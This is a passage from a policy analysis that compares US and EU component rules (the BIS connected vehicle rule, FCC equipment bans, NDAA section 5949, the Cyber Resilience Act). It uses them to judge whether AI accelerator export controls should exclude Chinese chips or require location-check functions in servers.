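**The connected vehicle rule** is the closest precedent, because BIS wrote it. It took effect in March 2025 and applies to passenger vehicles. BIS cannot inspect every software company in China that writes code for a car's modem, so the rule bars the carmaker from knowingly selling a car containing that code. It also bars imports of the hardware for a car's wireless connections, including the modem and the processor that runs it, but not brackets or fasteners.

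The carmaker or importer must generally send BIS a declaration 60 days before the first sale or import of a model year, and keep its records for ten years. BIS proposed that companies submit a full list of the software or hardware components, but dropped this after objections and now lets companies choose how to document their checks. A server maker would face similar problems if BIS asked it to trace every part on a board.

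BIS gave carmakers until model year 2027 to replace the software. They have until model year 2030 to replace the hardware, because a new modem means redesigning and retesting the car. Cars from model year 2027 are already on sale, so the software ban now applies, but it is too early to judge how well companies obey it. The rule also appears to affect suppliers that BIS does not regulate directly. The Italian tyre maker Pirelli, whose largest shareholder is the Chinese state company Sinochem, sells tyres with sensors that communicate with the car. In 2025 Pirelli warned that Sinochem's stake could limit sales of these tyres in the United States.

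The rule also differs from export controls in its legal basis. BIS issued it under emergency powers over technology connected to foreign adversaries, and those powers extend to imports and to sales inside the United States. BIS could plausibly use them to stop an American server maker from selling a server with Ascend accelerators to a data centre in Texas. It could not so easily use them to require a location check in a server with Korean or NVIDIA accelerators, because those chips are not connected to a foreign adversary.

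The **Federal Communications Commission (FCC)**, which regulates radio and telecommunications in the US, keeps a "Covered List" of equipment that the government considers a security risk, from companies including Huawei, ZTE and Hikvision. In November 2022, the FCC decided to stop approving new devices from these companies in the listed categories. A manufacturer could still put a Huawei radio module inside its own device, so in October 2025 the FCC voted 3–0 to refuse approval to devices containing such modules.

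The applicant must certify that its product contains no covered module. The FCC also created a procedure to stop further imports and sales of covered equipment it approved years ago, but owners can keep using what they have. Around the same time, the FCC's chairman said large online retailers had removed millions of listings for prohibited electronics. Those removals resulted from the existing restrictions, and it is too early to attribute much to the component decision.

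FCC rules cover servers because they emit radio interference. When a computer is built from separate parts, the rules can make the assembler, in this case the server maker, responsible for declaring that the finished machine complies. The October decision does not clearly cover an Ascend chip, because an accelerator is not a radio module, but the FCC asked for comments on extending the ban to other kinds of component.

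Section 5949 of the defence act for fiscal 2023 bars federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from the Chinese foundry SMIC or the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Congress passed it in December 2022 and delayed the ban for five years, so there are no enforcement results yet. It does not require agencies to remove equipment they already own.

Whether the section applies depends on who designed, made or supplied the chip. A server with an accelerator that Huawei designed and SMIC manufactured would fall under the ban because of SMIC. A server full of NVIDIA accelerators would also be banned if its storage drive used YMTC memory. A mandate based on 4A090 would treat these two servers very differently.

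Contractors may rely on certificates from their suppliers and do not need to commission independent audits. If they learn or suspect that a critical government system contains one of these chips, they must report it within 60 days. They must also pay to fix the problem. The law requires fairly little proof about a part that may be several suppliers away, but contractors have a strong reason to choose their suppliers carefully because they would have to pay for the replacement.

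Congress is considering more laws of this kind. *Cory Mills Unveils Amendment Protecting Military Installations From Chinese Components* (Quesada, 2026) describes an amendment to keep Chinese components out of data centres on military bases. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists another amendment, against buying certain chips made on silicon carbide wafers in China. The House adopted that one by voice vote.

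### Why adding a function is harder

A carmaker can comply with the connected vehicle rule without its Chinese supplier's cooperation by buying its modem from another company. However, a server maker required to add a location check has to obtain one that works with the accelerator it already uses, and the accelerator's designer may be the only company able to supply it.

The two kinds of law also involve different buyers. A federal agency does not want SMIC chips in its computers, so it has good reason to report any it finds. The buyer of an exported server gains little from a location check and may be the person the check is meant to catch. A supplier's certificate can be reasonable evidence that a part is absent, but it is poor evidence that a feature still works in someone else's data centre three years after the sale.

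Some laws require an assembler to add a component. Since May 2018, US safety rules have required new passenger vehicles to have a rear-view camera. The carmaker must fit the camera, even if another company makes it, and the image must cover a set area behind the car and appear within two seconds of shifting into reverse. A regulator can buy a car and test this in an afternoon. Drivers like the cameras and rarely try to disable them.

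The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is a better comparison for servers. It requires the manufacturer of a connected product to check the components it buys and to deal with security flaws in them, normally for at least five years. Most of its requirements apply from December 2027. If a component supplier abandons a flawed part, the manufacturer must still find a remedy. But it is easier to require a manufacturer to remedy a known flaw than to provide a secret key that the chip has never had.

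A rule that requires a function becomes more like a rule that excludes a component as the function becomes more demanding. Suppose BIS allowed exports of 4A090 servers only if each accelerator could sign its own replies to a location check. If a Korean chip designer refused to add this feature, the server maker would have to leave out that designer's chips.

BIS could deliberately accept a check on the server's board for the first few years and then require a key in the accelerator, as it gave carmakers longer for hardware than for software. Designers would have time to add the key, and server makers would tell them that future orders depended on it. Pirelli's difficulty suggests that such pressure can work on a supplier outside US control.

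Holding the assembler responsible works best when the component's supplier needs the American market. The connected vehicle rule controls sales in the United States, but the Chip Security Act would control only exports and later movements abroad. Since US customers buy about two thirds of the world's servers by value, a rule on domestic sales would put much more pressure on chip designers. A Korean designer whose chips are sold mainly in Korean servers to Korean data centres could ignore either kind of rule.

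### Which approach suits which chips

For Chinese accelerators, exclusion is the better fit. Huawei will not supply keys for a US location scheme, and General Prohibition Ten already makes it risky for American companies to install its Ascend chips. A domestic ban modelled on the connected vehicle rule would be easier to follow than that prohibition, because server makers would not have to investigate how each chip was made before using it. The ban would also cover future Chinese chips made without any American technology.

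Excluding those chips from American servers does not show where they are, and a Chinese server maker would still install them in servers for Chinese customers. Exclusion may be enough if the purpose is to keep suspect hardware out of American data centres, but it does little to show how much AI computing power exists and who has it.

The case for adding a function is stronger for accelerators from **allied designers**. Banning Korean chips would damage relations with South Korea for very little benefit. A board-level check or an audit could begin without the designer, and a later generation of the accelerator could have its own key. BIS would need to give small companies enough time, because they could lose every sale through American server makers if they missed a deadline. Too short a deadline could make a supposedly neutral mandate favour NVIDIA, which already has keys in its chips and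 software to use them.

Neither approach needs to involve a server brand for the cloud companies' own chips. A company such as Google can add the function itself or vouch for its hardware, as the June text allows.

An exclusion rule does not affect **servers already sold**. Carmakers can keep selling older model years, the FCC lets owners keep their devices, and section 5949 leaves existing equipment in place. Only an added function, such as a BMC update, can help with these servers. The Chip Security Act would not clearly require an update for servers already abroad, because its duty arises when someone exports, reexports or transfers the product. A resale within Malaysia could count as a transfer, and the seller might then have to install the update first. A server that stays with its original owner would probably not be updated.

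**Smuggled accelerators** call for two kinds of duty on server makers. Server makers could add a registered identity to each new machine. They could also refuse to install, repair or update any accelerator with no record of a lawful sale, much as a contractor refuses a chip without a supplier's certificate. The second duty is inexpensive and does not depend on the accelerator's features, although the server maker would need the designer's list of genuine serial numbers to catch forgeries. It would make stolen and diverted chips harder to use in the legitimate repair and resale trade, but it would not affect a workshop in China that builds its own servers.
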